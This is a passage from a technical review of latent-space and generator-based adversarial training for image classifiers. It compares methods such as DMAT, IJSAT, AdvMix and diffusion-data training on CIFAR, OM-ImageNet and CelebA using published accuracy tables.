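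The search had 650 queries for each of 20 pairs of a true class and a wrong target class. Against a pixel-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, it succeeded for every pair and found an average of 203 images per pair that produced the target class. Random codes from the same region succeeded for 85% of the pairs but found an average of only 11 such images. Counting a pair as broken after one success would therefore barely distinguish the search from random sampling. The number and variety of failures are more informative, if people check that the images still show the intended class.

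No classifier adversarially trained in latent space has yet been tested against either of the 2026 attacks. *Latent Transfer Attack* tested its attack against pixel-based adversarial training and four defences that clean the image or add noise. Gibson and colleagues attacked ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, and left training on the adversarial images they found to future work.

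## Do the results hold on natural images that the generator cannot reproduce exactly?

The results hold only partly. On the photographs that Lin and colleagues used to make OM-ImageNet, DMAT was still more accurate than pixel training on clean images and under most unforeseen attacks, but somewhat less accurate under PGD. On CIFAR-10, where the generator reproduced images poorly, DMAT was 10.6 points less accurate than pixel training under AutoAttack. Replacing the GAN with an invertible flow closes most of that gap, but a flow can produce any image, so "on-manifold" no longer has a clear meaning.

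### The photographs behind OM-ImageNet

Every image in OM-ImageNet is StyleGAN's reconstruction of a photograph and lacks some of its fine detail. Lin and colleagues also ran their classifiers, without further training, on the 7,200 original test photographs. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training method | Clean, reconstructions | Clean, photographs | PGD-50, reconstructions | PGD-50, photographs |
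|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.72 | 67.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AT | 73.31 | 71.08 | 38.88 | 37.32 |
| OM-AT, one latent step | 80.77 | 79.15 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| OM-AT, five latent steps | 78.10 | 73.88 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| DMAT | 77.96 | 74.72 | 37.86 | 34.63 |

DMAT's lead over AT on clean images shrinks from 4.7 points to 3.6, and its deficit under PGD-50 grows from 1.0 to 2.7. The normally trained classifier loses the most clean accuracy, 7.5 points.

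A classifier can fail on an unattacked photograph for the same reason that it fails under pixel noise. In the three-pixel example, the generator always leaves the third pixel at 0. Suppose that a photograph has the values (1, 0, −0.12), so that its reconstruction is (1, 0, 0). The classifier with weights (1, 0, 10) gives the reconstruction a score of 1 and the photograph a score of −0.2, which is wrong. For a deep network with score $s$, the difference is roughly

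$$s(x)-s(G(w)) \;\approx\; \nabla s\cdot r, \qquad r = x-G(w)$$

where $r$ is the detail that the generator left out. Pixel training makes the score less sensitive to small changes like $r$, which would explain why AT loses less clean accuracy than normal training. It can't be the whole explanation, because OM-AT with one latent step has almost no pixel robustness and yet loses only 1.6 points.

DMAT's advantage under unforeseen attacks carries over to the photographs almost unchanged:

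| Attack | AT, photographs | OM-AT (five steps), photographs | DMAT, photographs | DMAT's lead over AT | The same lead on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 23.28 | 32.34 | 36.25 | +12.97 | +12.02 |
| Snow | 45.88 | 36.66 | 50.56 | +4.68 | +4.80 |
| Elastic | 46.72 | 46.50 | 54.14 | +7.42 | +5.77 |
| Gabor | 46.17 | 7.25 | 45.39 | −0.78 | +1.18 |
| JPEG | 9.00 | 0.52 | 13.29 | +4.29 | +4.08 |
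| L2 | 39.72 | 8.38 | 48.42 | +8.70 | +9.38 |

The average lead is 6.2 points on both sets of images. The difference on Gabor noise is small enough to be due to chance in a test set of this size. Oddly, OM-AT withstands fog and snow better on photographs than on the reconstructions it trained on (by 8 to 10 points for the five-step version), and Lin and colleagues don't explain why.

The table leaves out the L1 attack because of the apparent copying error mentioned earlier, which Lin and colleagues didn't correct in the conference version. The main paper omits the strengths of the other attacks, but the supplement gives them. Each attack ran for 200 steps at a single strength.

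### What the photograph test leaves out

All of these classifiers trained on reconstructions. A defender who has photographs would normally run AT on them, but the table contains no such classifier. One of the conference's reviewers pointed this out to Lin and colleagues and said it was unclear whether DMAT would outperform one. AT usually lowers clean accuracy, but here it beats normal training by 3.9 points on clean photographs. The table therefore measures how well each classifier handles the switch from reconstructions to photographs, as well as how robust it is. The meta-reviewer, who summed up the reviews, doubted that the defence works but considered the dataset an interesting idea.

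Latent attacks are also missing, although they gave DMAT its largest advantage on reconstructions. An attacker could get around the lack of an exact code by adding only the change that the latent shift produces:

$$x' = x + G(w+v) - G(w)$$

With $v=0$, this returns the photograph itself. Another reviewer asked for a similar test on natural images, but the published paper doesn't include one.

In their reply to the reviewers, Lin and colleagues also considered projecting photographs onto the manifold before classifying them. Three reviewers objected that the attack in this experiment ignored the projection. An attacker who knew about the projection would include it in the search, as in the attacks on Defense-GAN described earlier.

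It is also unclear how far these photographs are from the manifold. One reviewer considered the distinction artificial, because the training and test photographs come from the same source and the generator was supposed to have learned that source. Plotting accuracy against reconstruction error for each photograph would show whether the error causes the losses, but Lin and colleagues report no such analysis.

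Lin and colleagues may have trained their generator, StyleGAN, on many of the test photographs. They report in the main paper that they trained it on their own 69,480 training images, but in the supplement that they used the training set of Mixed-10, which contains 77,237 images. Mixed-10 has only 3,000 test images, so at least 4,200 of their 7,200 test photographs must come from its training set. If the supplement is right, StyleGAN was trained on more than half of the test photographs and would probably reproduce new ones less well.

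A generator can also fail to produce some kinds of images at all, which is a separate problem from reconstruction error. The latent search then misses the changes that matter for those images. The supplement gives this missing coverage as a reason for using only ten classes, since even large GANs trained on all of ImageNet produce less varied images than the dataset contains.

### DMAT on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

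Lau and colleagues supplied part of the missing comparison with their tests on CIFAR-10. They trained a GAN on the dataset and used the same kind of search as Lin and colleagues to find a code for each training image. DMAT trained on the resulting reconstructions, while every classifier faced the original test photographs. The classifiers were ResNet-18 networks, with a pixel radius of 8/255 and a latent radius of 0.02. The accuracies in percent were:

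| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Elastic | JPEG | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 84.15 | 49.85 | 44.71 | 45.16 | 26.71 | 18.75 |
| DMAT | 82.77 | 45.01 | 34.08 | 56.72 | 38.42 | 28.60 |
| IAT | 86.45 | 47.88 | 41.27 | 59.09 | 31.15 | 22.97 |
| MART | 82.81 | 53.25 | 45.58 | 56.48 | 28.40 | 20.40 |
| TRADES | 82.86 | 53.88 | 48.87 | 54.73 | 32.55 | 22.72 |
| IJSAT | 83.16 | 53.68 | 47.58 | 59.74 | 30.01 | 23.18 |

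DMAT no longer improves clean accuracy, which is consistent with the earlier finding that its gains shrink on harder datasets. Its accuracy also drops by 10.9 points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack, compared with 5.0 to 7.7 points for the other methods, so PGD seems to overestimate DMAT's robustness on this dataset. The same could be true on OM-ImageNet, where Lin and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

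DMAT beats AT by 10 to 12 points on the three attacks not used in its training. But AT is an unusually weak baseline for elastic warping, since every other robust method in the table scores at least 54%. DMAT's lead under the JPEG and L2 attacks is more impressive. Lau and colleagues attribute its gains on unseen attacks to the inexact reconstructions.

The results on CIFAR-100 are different again:

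| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Elastic | JPEG | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 57.72 | 25.62 | 22.08 | 28.37 | 15.37 | 10.45 |
| DMAT | 59.99 | 22.49 | 19.34 | 28.25 | 12.56 | 8.71 |
| TRADES | 56.46 | 28.45 | 23.30 | 26.46 | 16.92 | 13.01 |
| MART | 52.81 | 29.49 | 24.09 | 27.71 | 16.08 | 14.16 |
| IJSAT | 55.83 | 29.84 | 23.97 | 33.47 | 17.28 | 14.95 |

Here DMAT has 2.3 points more clean accuracy than AT but does worse under every attack, including those it was not trained on. Its accuracy also no longer drops unusually far from PGD-20 to AutoAttack, falling by 3.2 points compared with 3.5 for AT. So DMAT does not always protect against unforeseen attacks or give misleading PGD results. Both probably depend on the generator and the dataset.

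Xiao and colleagues trained on both kinds of attack with their VAEs and obtained a milder result. On MNIST, the combined classifier scored 95.7% under pixel PGD and 96.0% under latent PGD, nearly as good as or better than the classifier that specialised in each attack. On CIFAR-10, the comparison was:

| Training method | Clean | Single-step pixel attack | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
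| Pixel | 80.72 | 56.42 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| Latent | 78.93 | 10.64 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| Both | 79.21 | 50.19 | 49.77 | 28.54 |

When Xiao and colleagues added the latent attack, accuracy under pixel PGD fell by only 0.4 points, compared with 4.8 for DMAT in Lau and colleagues' test. The drop may have been smaller because Xiao and colleagues added both kinds of adversarial example to the original training data, so the classifier also trained on real photographs.

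But the PGD results may be misleading here too. PGD lowered the pixel-trained classifier's accuracy by 6.2 points more than the single-step attack did, as expected from a stronger search, but the extra steps changed the combined classifier's accuracy by only 0.4 points. This weakly suggests that PGD missed some adversarial examples, and Xiao and colleagues didn't report AutoAttack results that could confirm it.

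### Replacing the GAN with a flow

Lau and colleagues compared a GAN with Glow not only for the joint attack, as described earlier, but also for DMAT. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent:

| Training method | Generator | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Elastic | JPEG | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint attack | GAN | 76.43 | 47.04 | 43.10 | 39.35 | 18.63 | 26.09 |
| Joint attack | Flow | 82.75 | 53.15 | 47.47 | 59.67 | 28.79 | 22.69 |
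| DMAT | GAN | 82.77 | 45.01 | 34.08 | 56.72 | 38.42 | 28.60 |
| DMAT | Flow | 86.49 | 49.58 | 43.37 | 59.71 | 26.75 | 18.80 |

For the joint attack, the flow raises clean accuracy by 6.3 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 4.4 points. The paper's text gives about 10 and 14 points, which the table doesn't support. For DMAT, the gains are 3.7 and 9.3 points. With a flow, DMAT's clean accuracy is 2.3 points higher than AT's, and its AutoAttack accuracy is only 1.3 points lower.

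These gains come from more than better latent codes. Using a flow also removes the mismatch that arises with a GAN, where the classifier trains on reconstructions but is tested on photographs. As discussed earlier, changing the generator also alters the length of the code and the effect of a given radius. For DMAT, the attack may also have changed, because Lau and colleagues label the flow version "DMAT + JSA", after their joint attack.

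The radius is uncertain because Lau and colleagues give it as 0.02 in their description of the experiments but 0.002 in their discussion of the joint attack. At the smaller value, the flow's latent perturbation would be very weak, and part of its advantage over the GAN could come from changing the images less.

The flow makes protection against L2 attacks worse in both comparisons. DMAT with a flow scores 26.75% under JPEG and 18.80% under L2, nearly identical to AT, so DMAT's large lead on these two attacks disappears when the generator reproduces the images exactly. This supports Lau and colleagues' view that the lead came from training on inexact reconstructions, and suggests that the latent search contributed little to it. Inexact reconstructions can't explain DMAT's lead under L2 on OM-ImageNet, however, because AT also trained on reconstructions there.

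An experiment could separate these effects by running AT on the GAN's reconstructions with no latent shift. *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion* (2026) uses a similar control for another question. It compares classifiers trained on original images, on an autoencoder's latent codes, and on the images decoded from those codes. If the classifier for decoded images does better than the one for latent codes, lost information can't explain the gap, because the decoder can recover that information from the codes. Comparing the classifiers for original and decoded images measures how much imperfect reconstruction hurts performance, and OM-ImageNet lacks this comparison.

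### What does "on-manifold" mean for a flow?

Lau and colleagues call a manifold exact if every image has a latent code:

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X},\ \exists z \ \text{ such that } \ G(z)=x$$

Even an untrained flow can reproduce any image exactly, because its architecture makes it invertible. This includes television static and every pixel-based adversarial example. In the sense used for GANs and VAEs, a flow's learned manifold is therefore the whole pixel space, and no perturbation can leave it.

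The only remaining constraint is the limit on distance between latent codes. This limit could still be a useful way to choose perturbations, but that depends on the flow providing a sensible measure of distance rather than on a surface of realistic images.

The distance isn't unique either. *Principal Manifold Flows* (2022) points out that infinitely many transformations turn a flow's latent space into another equally valid one. For example, if the codes follow a standard normal distribution, rotating them changes neither that distribution nor the probability the flow gives each image. But an L∞ box of radius 0.02 allows the shift (0.02, 0.02), which a 45-degree rotation can turn into (0.028, 0), outside the box. The set of images that the attack can reach therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. An L2 ball, which Yüksel and colleagues used, is unaffected by rotation, though not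 by every other valid transformation. Principal manifold flows reduce this arbitrariness by training the flow to align its latent axes with the main directions in which the data vary.

Another option is to define on-manifold images by their probability, which a flow can compute for any image:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z\big(G^{-1}(x)\big) + \log\big|\det J_{G^{-1}}(x)\big|$$

The first term is the probability density of the code. The second corrects for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around the image. An attack could reject images whose density falls below a threshold. Lau and colleagues limit only the size of the shift and do not check the density.

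Short steps in the latent space don't guarantee realistic results. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) studies a related search, which explains a classifier's answer by changing the input until the answer changes. On a small artificial dataset with a hole in it, ordinary gradient steps in the latent space of a flow or a VAE could leave the region that contains data. The paper proposes measuring distance so that paths through sparse regions count as longer. Diffusion models have a similar problem. In *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues describe how small errors accumulate over the denoising steps of existing attacks and push the images off the data manifold.

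### IJSAT against strong pixel training

IJSAT uses a flow on CIFAR-10, so reconstruction error doesn't affect its results. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 47.58%, which is 2.9 points higher than AT but 1.3 points lower than TRADES. TRADES also does better under the JPEG attack, while IJSAT leads by 5 points under elastic warping. IJSAT and TRADES are nearly equal on clean images and under L2 attacks.

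Lau and colleagues also added the joint attack to three pixel-based methods. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Elastic | JPEG | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | −1.40 | +2.76 | +14.51 | +2.03 | +3.94 |
| MART | −1.48 | +0.95 | +2.67 | +1.90 | +3.81 |
| TRADES | −0.16 | +0.23 | +3.93 | 0.00 | +1.46 |

The averages printed with these results don't match the columns, so only the individual figures are usable. The better a method already withstands AutoAttack, the less the joint perturbation adds. The gain of 0.23 points for TRADES is 23 of the 10,000 test images, too few to rule out chance. Gains against elastic warping are more consistent, which fits the earlier finding that latent training helps most against smooth changes over large areas.

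On CIFAR-100, IJSAT matches MART under AutoAttack and outperforms every other method compared under the three unseen attacks, but its clean accuracy is 1.9 points lower than AT's.

Lau and colleagues also tested IJSAT on CIFAR-10-C, which applies fifteen common corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test photographs without any attacker optimising them. With its pixel radius reduced to 1/255 for this test, IJSAT scored 84.6%, compared with 74.3% for normal training, 82.7% for L∞ training and 83.4% for L2 training. The best competing method, a faster form of training against LPIPS-limited attacks, reached 84.1%, so most of the improvement over normal training does not require a flow. Without pixel perturbation, IJSAT reached 96.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 0.3 points more than Yüksel and colleagues' adversarial latent training, which also used Glow.

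### Full ImageNet, medical images and diffusion autoencoders

No published work appears to test DMAT or IJSAT on all of ImageNet or on medical images. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 uses generative models in other ways, most of which don't require reproducing a given photograph.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds images from a diffusion model to the training data and trains the classifier to align its internal features with the diffusion model's. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, mainly with AutoAttack, this combination consistently improved pixel-based adversarial training. The synthetic images supplement the real ones, so reconstruction error doesn't arise. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains only a small classifier on a frozen diffusion model's features, without adversarial training. This gave some robustness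 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with little compute, but clean and robust accuracy were both lower than in the best adversarially trained networks.

*Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* is closer to the idea of a learned manifold. It trains a simple autoencoder on clean images and uses it to project images towards the clean distribution as part of adversarial training. OM-AT and DMAT instead use the generator to search for new attacks.

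In medicine, reconstruction error could be especially harmful, because a diagnosis may depend on a detail small enough for a generator to lose. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) combined adversarial training with data augmentation and compared this method with six others on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound images. Their method was more robust to attacks and to changes in the source of the images, while accuracy on clean images stayed high. This makes it a natural baseline for future tests of latent training on medical images.

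A diffusion autoencoder might offer a way around the choice between a GAN's inexact codes and a flow's very long ones. Its encoder summarises an image in a short code, and a diffusion model uses this code to generate the image again. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) uses such a model to generate altered images that can correct a classifier's mistakes. It first approximates the classifier by a linear function of the code, with weights $w$. For a code $z$ and a chosen direction $v_k$, it then computes the shift

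$$\delta = -\frac{2\,w^{\top}z}{w^{\top}v_k}\,v_k$$

Substituting this into the linear function gives $w^{\top}(z+\delta) = -w^{\top}z$, so the altered code lies equally far on the other side of the decision boundary. This calculation replaces the iterative search of OM-PGD with a single step and needs no gradients through the diffusion model, which would avoid much of the computation that a diffusion model adds to adversarial training. But the shift has no size limit and becomes very large when $v_k$ is nearly parallel to the boundary. A version for adversarial training would need to limit the size of the shift and check that the original label is still correct for the altered image.

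## Is the worst-case search better than random samples from the same generator?

Worst-case search is better when the variations that matter are rare in the generator's output, or when an attacker will run a similar search against the classifier. When the generator produces every variation equally often, random samples do about as well on ordinary images, and sometimes better. For robustness to pixel attacks, the best results on CIFAR-10 come from ordinary adversarial training on millions of extra images drawn from a diffusion model, rather than from latent-space search.

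### The missing control

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a latent-trained one sees generated variations of its training images, and those variations are the worst that a gradient search could find. Separating these two effects requires a comparison with a classifier trained on random variations from the same generator. Random variations take far less computation, since each needs one forward pass through the generator and no gradient steps. Lin and colleagues did not train such a classifier on OM-ImageNet, and Poursaeed and colleagues did not include one when they compared GAT with five other defences.

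A fair control can't simply reuse the attack's radius. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a code of $k$ numbers, a small shift of length η changes the loss by

$$\text{worst direction:}\quad \eta\,\|g\| \qquad\qquad \text{typical random direction:}\quad \pm\,\eta\,\|g\|/\sqrt{k}$$

For StyleGAN's 512-number code, a random shift therefore has about 1/23 of the effect of a worst-case shift of the same size, and it may lower the loss instead of raising it. Random methods need much larger shifts to have a noticeable effect.

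Existing comparisons with random samples have mixed results. With a flow on CIFAR-10, Yüksel and colleagues' adversarial perturbations beat random ones by 10 points using 5% of the data, but by only 0.3 points using all of it. Stutz and colleagues found worst-case image transformations more useful than random ones. In Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 test, random samples did as well as worst cases on real corruptions but 12 points worse under the strongest attack.

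### AdvMix: changing only what the label doesn't depend on

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, made this comparison the centre of their experiments. Their method, AdvMix, splits the latent code into a part $z_\parallel$ that may affect the label and a part $z_\perp$ that doesn't:

$$P(y \mid z_\parallel, z_\perp) = P(y \mid z_\parallel)$$

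Training then minimises the loss under the worst choice of the irrelevant part:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(z_\parallel,\,y)}\Big[\max_{\tilde z_\perp \in Z_\perp} L\big(f_\theta(G(z_\parallel,\tilde z_\perp)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The control, RandMix, replaces the maximum with a single random draw of $\tilde z_\perp$. Everything else stays the same.

StyleGAN provides the split through style mixing. Gowal and colleagues keep a photograph's codes for the coarse early layers, which control things like pose, and replace those for the fine late layers with the codes of a randomly generated image. On faces, this changes skin tone, make-up or lighting. OM-AT searches only near a photograph's own code, whereas AdvMix can give the fine layers any codes the generator normally uses.

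For each training image, the search

1. draws a random code and takes its fine-layer part as the starting point,
2. takes seven gradient steps of size 0.005, staying within an L∞ distance of 0.03 from that start,
3. repeats this from five random starts, and
4. keeps the image with the highest loss.

The worst-case search takes 35 gradient steps through StyleGAN per image, compared with one forward pass for RandMix. Both methods also need a latent code for every training photograph, and finding each code takes a 2,000-step inversion. Many codes produce nearly the same image, but some give poor results when mixed. The inversion therefore includes an extra term that favours codes whose mixed versions still resemble the photograph.

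AdvMix has two advantages over RandMix. It chooses among five random draws, and it improves each one with gradient steps. Gowal and colleagues don't report results for keeping the worst of five random draws without using gradients, which would take much less compute and might give part of the benefit.

### Coloured digits

The first experiment, Color-MNIST, tests whether a classifier learns a digit's shape or its colour. Each digit class in the training set has its own typical colour, with some random spread around it. The test digits have random colours, so a classifier that relies on colour fails. Colour predicts the training labels almost perfectly when the spread is small, and less reliably as the spread grows. At every spread, RandMix and AdvMix beat normal training, mixup and pixel-based adversarial training, though the gaps narrowed as the spread grew. Random sampling works well here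 because all ten colours are equally common in the generator's training data.

Gowal and colleagues then made some colours rare by training StyleGAN mostly on one or two digit classes. In a harsher version, they used only red, green and blue digits, made red dominant, and replaced the convolutional classifier with a linear one. The figures are percentage accuracies on test digits with unbiased colours.

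| Classifier | StyleGAN's training data | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Balanced | 99.11 | 99.19 |
| Convolutional | Mostly zeros and ones | 98.87 | 99.07 |
| Convolutional | Mostly zeros | 97.63 | 98.79 |
| Linear | Balanced | 88.55 | 85.07 |
| Linear | 99% red | 83.18 | 85.02 |
| Linear | 99.9% red | 53.56 | 85.00 |

RandMix loses 35 points as the share of red digits grows, while AdvMix stays at 85%. MNIST has 60,000 training digits, so at 99.9% red, RandMix would give the classifier only about 60 green or blue digits per pass over the data. The five random starts alone can't explain AdvMix's stability, because they would include a green or blue digit for only about one image in 200. The gradient steps, or their interaction with the choice of start, probably account for much of it.

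With balanced colours, however, random mixing beats AdvMix by 3.5 points. Poursaeed and colleagues cite this as a weakness of AdvMix. Gowal and colleagues suggest it happens because adversarial training can be unstable, but there is also a simpler explanation.

### Why rare variations favour the search

Random sampling and worst-case search minimise different quantities. Suppose that a share $p$ of the generator's images show a rare variation. Training then aims to minimise approximately

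$$\text{random:}\quad (1-p)\,L_{\text{common}} + p\,L_{\text{rare}} \qquad\qquad \text{worst case:}\quad \max\big(L_{\text{common}},\,L_{\text{rare}}\big)$$

As $p$ shrinks, random training gives less weight to errors on the rare variation, while the worst-case objective doesn't depend on $p$ as long as the search can reach the rare images.

An invented example with three possible classifiers shows both effects. The figures are error rates in percent.

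| Classifier | Red | Green | Blue | Average, equal colours | Average, 99.9% red | Worst colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 90 | 90 | 62.7 | 8.1 | 90 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 16 |
| C | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14 |

Worst-case training leads to C whatever the mix of colours. Random training leads to B when the colours are balanced and to A when nearly all digits are red. On a balanced test set, B is 88% accurate, C 86% and A 37%. Gowal and colleagues' linear experiment shows roughly the same pattern. When random samples match the test images, minimising the average loss on them is the right goal, and concentrating on the worst colour lowers accuracy somewhat.

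The conflict is strongest for a classifier too simple to handle all colours well, such as a linear one. The convolutional network reached 99% with either method on balanced data. Neither method can help with a variation the generator never learned to produce.

### Faces

On CelebA, Gowal and colleagues used a StyleGAN pretrained by others. They classified four attributes but named only smiling, because the other three have sensitive connotations. Their attack test used ten random starts with 20 steps each. Accuracies are in percent, and the averages cover all four attributes.

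| Training method | Smiling, clean | Smiling, under attack | Average, clean | Average, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.22 | 18.60 | 87.1 | 15.6 |
| mixup | 90.95 | 30.49 | 87.5 | 21.1 |
| Cutout | 90.44 | 17.55 | 87.2 | 20.5 |
| CutMix | 90.88 | 15.46 | 88.1 | 12.5 |
| AT, radius 4/255 | 91.11 | 60.93 | 86.1 | 43.1 |
| AT, radius 8/255 | 89.29 | 56.19 | 84.6 | 42.4 |
| RandMix | 90.36 | 23.51 | 87.0 | 16.6 |
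| AdvMix | 92.29 | 74.55 | 88.7 | 69.1 |

AdvMix lowered the error rate of smile detection from 9.78% to 7.71%, a relative reduction of 21%. Its error rate was 13% lower than that of the next best method for this attribute, pixel training at radius 4/255. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and needs no generator, comes within 0.7 points of AdvMix's average clean accuracy and is slightly better on one of the unnamed attributes.

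Random mixing (RandMix) was no better than normal training on average. It used the same generator and codes as AdvMix, so these alone don't explain AdvMix's gain. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the training and test photographs differ slightly in fine style, and that the search finds difficult styles that random draws rarely produce. They didn't measure whether the photographs differ in this way, and they don't report how much the results vary between runs.

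The methods differ more clearly under attack. RandMix gives almost no protection, as we would expect, because it lowers the average loss while the attacker looks for the worst case. Pixel training protects far better than RandMix, although it included no style changes. Its protection transfers better here than on OM-ImageNet, perhaps because each of these tasks has only two classes.

The method depends on fine style not affecting the label. This is plausible for smiling, but readers can't check it for the three unnamed attributes. Poursaeed and colleagues object that AdvMix gives up useful variation by leaving the coarse layers alone, since coarse changes don't alter a label such as gender. The two positions are compatible, because GAT moves each style variable by at most 0.04, while AdvMix replaces whole layers, and replacing a face's coarse layers could easily produce a different person.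 Poursaeed and colleagues also object that inverting a whole dataset takes a lot of computation and that the tests used low-resolution images, only 64 by 64 pixels for the CelebA classifiers.

### Drawing new images instead

A defender can also sample new images from the generator, add them to the training set and run ordinary pixel attacks on both the original and the new images. A diffusion model that takes the class as an input also supplies the labels. This approach is meant to reduce robust overfitting, a known weakness of adversarial training in which accuracy under attack keeps improving on the training images but starts to fall on the test images. Jalal and colleagues saw a similar gap between training and test images on MNIST.

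Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, publish AutoAttack results for many trained networks, which makes it possible to follow one architecture over several years. These are accuracies in percent for a large Wide ResNet (WRN-70-16) on CIFAR-10, under an L∞ attack with a radius of 8/255:

| Year | Extra training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
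| 2020 | Real photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | From an early diffusion model | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| 2021 | 100 million from an early diffusion model | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | 50 million from a better diffusion model | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Training recipes also improved, so the generated images explain only part of the gain. Still, by the end of 2021, models trained with generated images were slightly more robust than models trained with extra photographs had been in 2020. The 2023 result comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which used no additional real images to train its diffusion model. In 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reached 73.71% with a larger network.

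*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* mentions earlier evidence that diffusion-generated images are easier to classify than real ones, whereas a latent search looks for images that are as hard as possible. Training on very many of these easy images has still been highly effective for pixel robustness, provided that a pixel attack makes each one hard during training.

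*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises findings that better synthetic images make adversarial training more efficient, while poor ones limit the benefit of scaling. It also cites a prediction that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will plateau at about 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too. Pixel attacks can therefore also change an image's true label, though this is a much smaller problem than with large latent shifts.

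### Current records

The 73.71% result is still the highest CIFAR-10 figure in RobustBench's model list, which has no entries after 2024. Bunzel gives 75.28% for a different network, MeanSparse WRN-94-16, in a July 2026 analysis of the same leaderboard, but Croce and colleagues list that network at 73.10%, possibly because they record the result of the strongest known attack on each model. Both networks classify about 93.6% of clean images correctly, almost six points below the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison.

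On ImageNet, the list's best robust accuracy is 59.68% at a radius of 4/255, achieved by a large vision transformer pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images. Its accuracy on clean images is 78.62%. The advantage of generated data is thus clearest on CIFAR-10, where real training images are scarce.

These records cover only small pixel changes. In an example from Croce and colleagues, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest simulated fog, an ordinary classifier scored 74.4%, while three L∞-trained classifiers scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. One of the three had trained on extra photographs and still scored only 31.1%, so more data for pixel training doesn't automatically protect against the smooth, large-scale changes that latent training helps with most.

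### Using the diffusion model's internal features

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* takes more from the diffusion model than its images. The method, diffusion representation alignment (DRA), uses the model's hidden activations, not its latent codes. For each training image $x$, it

1. runs the usual pixel attack to get an attacked image $x'$,
2. adds a little random noise to the unattacked image, passes it through the frozen diffusion model and records the activations $\psi(x)$ from a middle layer, and
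3. trains the classifier so that its own internal features $\phi(x')$ resemble those activations.

The complete loss is

$$L_{\text{AT}} \;-\; \lambda\,\cos\big(p(\phi(x')),\,\psi(x)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss and the cosine measures how closely the two lists of features point in the same direction. The small network $p$ translates between the two kinds of features, and λ is 1.2. The diffusion model plays no part once training ends, so the classifier is as fast as before.

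The table shows accuracy in percent without and with alignment. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer and ConvNeXt-B a modern convolutional network.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 84.62 → 89.18 | 55.27 → 57.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12 → 92.32 | 63.35 → 64.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 → 93.17 | 67.31 → 67.86 |
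| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35 → 95.13 | 71.31 → 72.03 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91 → 74.53 | 49.40 → 51.77 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 → 76.30 | 54.34 → 56.42 |

Clean and robust accuracy rise in every row. The gains are modest but larger than the variation across three runs. On ImageNet under AutoAttack, generated images alone add 4.9 points and alignment alone adds 2.4. Using the diffusion model in both ways adds 7.0, nearly the sum of the separate gains. The gains are bigger under an L2 attack not used in training, at 4.1 points for ConvNeXt-B and 5.1 for a vision transformer, both trained with generated images.

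Alignment adds only 4% to the training time on CIFAR and 13% on ImageNet. With one million generated images, 400 epochs with alignment gave 64.09%, about the same as the 63.96% from 800 epochs without it. This is one of the few results here where a generator clearly saves computation.

Several controls suggest that the benefit depends on the features coming from a diffusion model. Aligning with a classifier that had the same architecture and was trained on equally noisy images gave 62.62% robust accuracy, lower than without alignment. On ImageNet, features from three other pretrained networks made training collapse within a few epochs, even at a much lower λ. Features from Stable Diffusion helped, though less than those from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The proposed explanation is that learning to remove noise produces features that are varied but not very sensitive to fine detail.

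Such features aren't robust enough by themselves. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, which relies on them alone, reported 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for one of its classifiers. The features depend on random noise, which can interfere with an attack. When the DRA study attacked the same configuration with gradients averaged over many random draws, accuracy fell to 17.3%. RobustBench excludes randomised defences for this reason.

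### Latent search and synthetic data at equal compute

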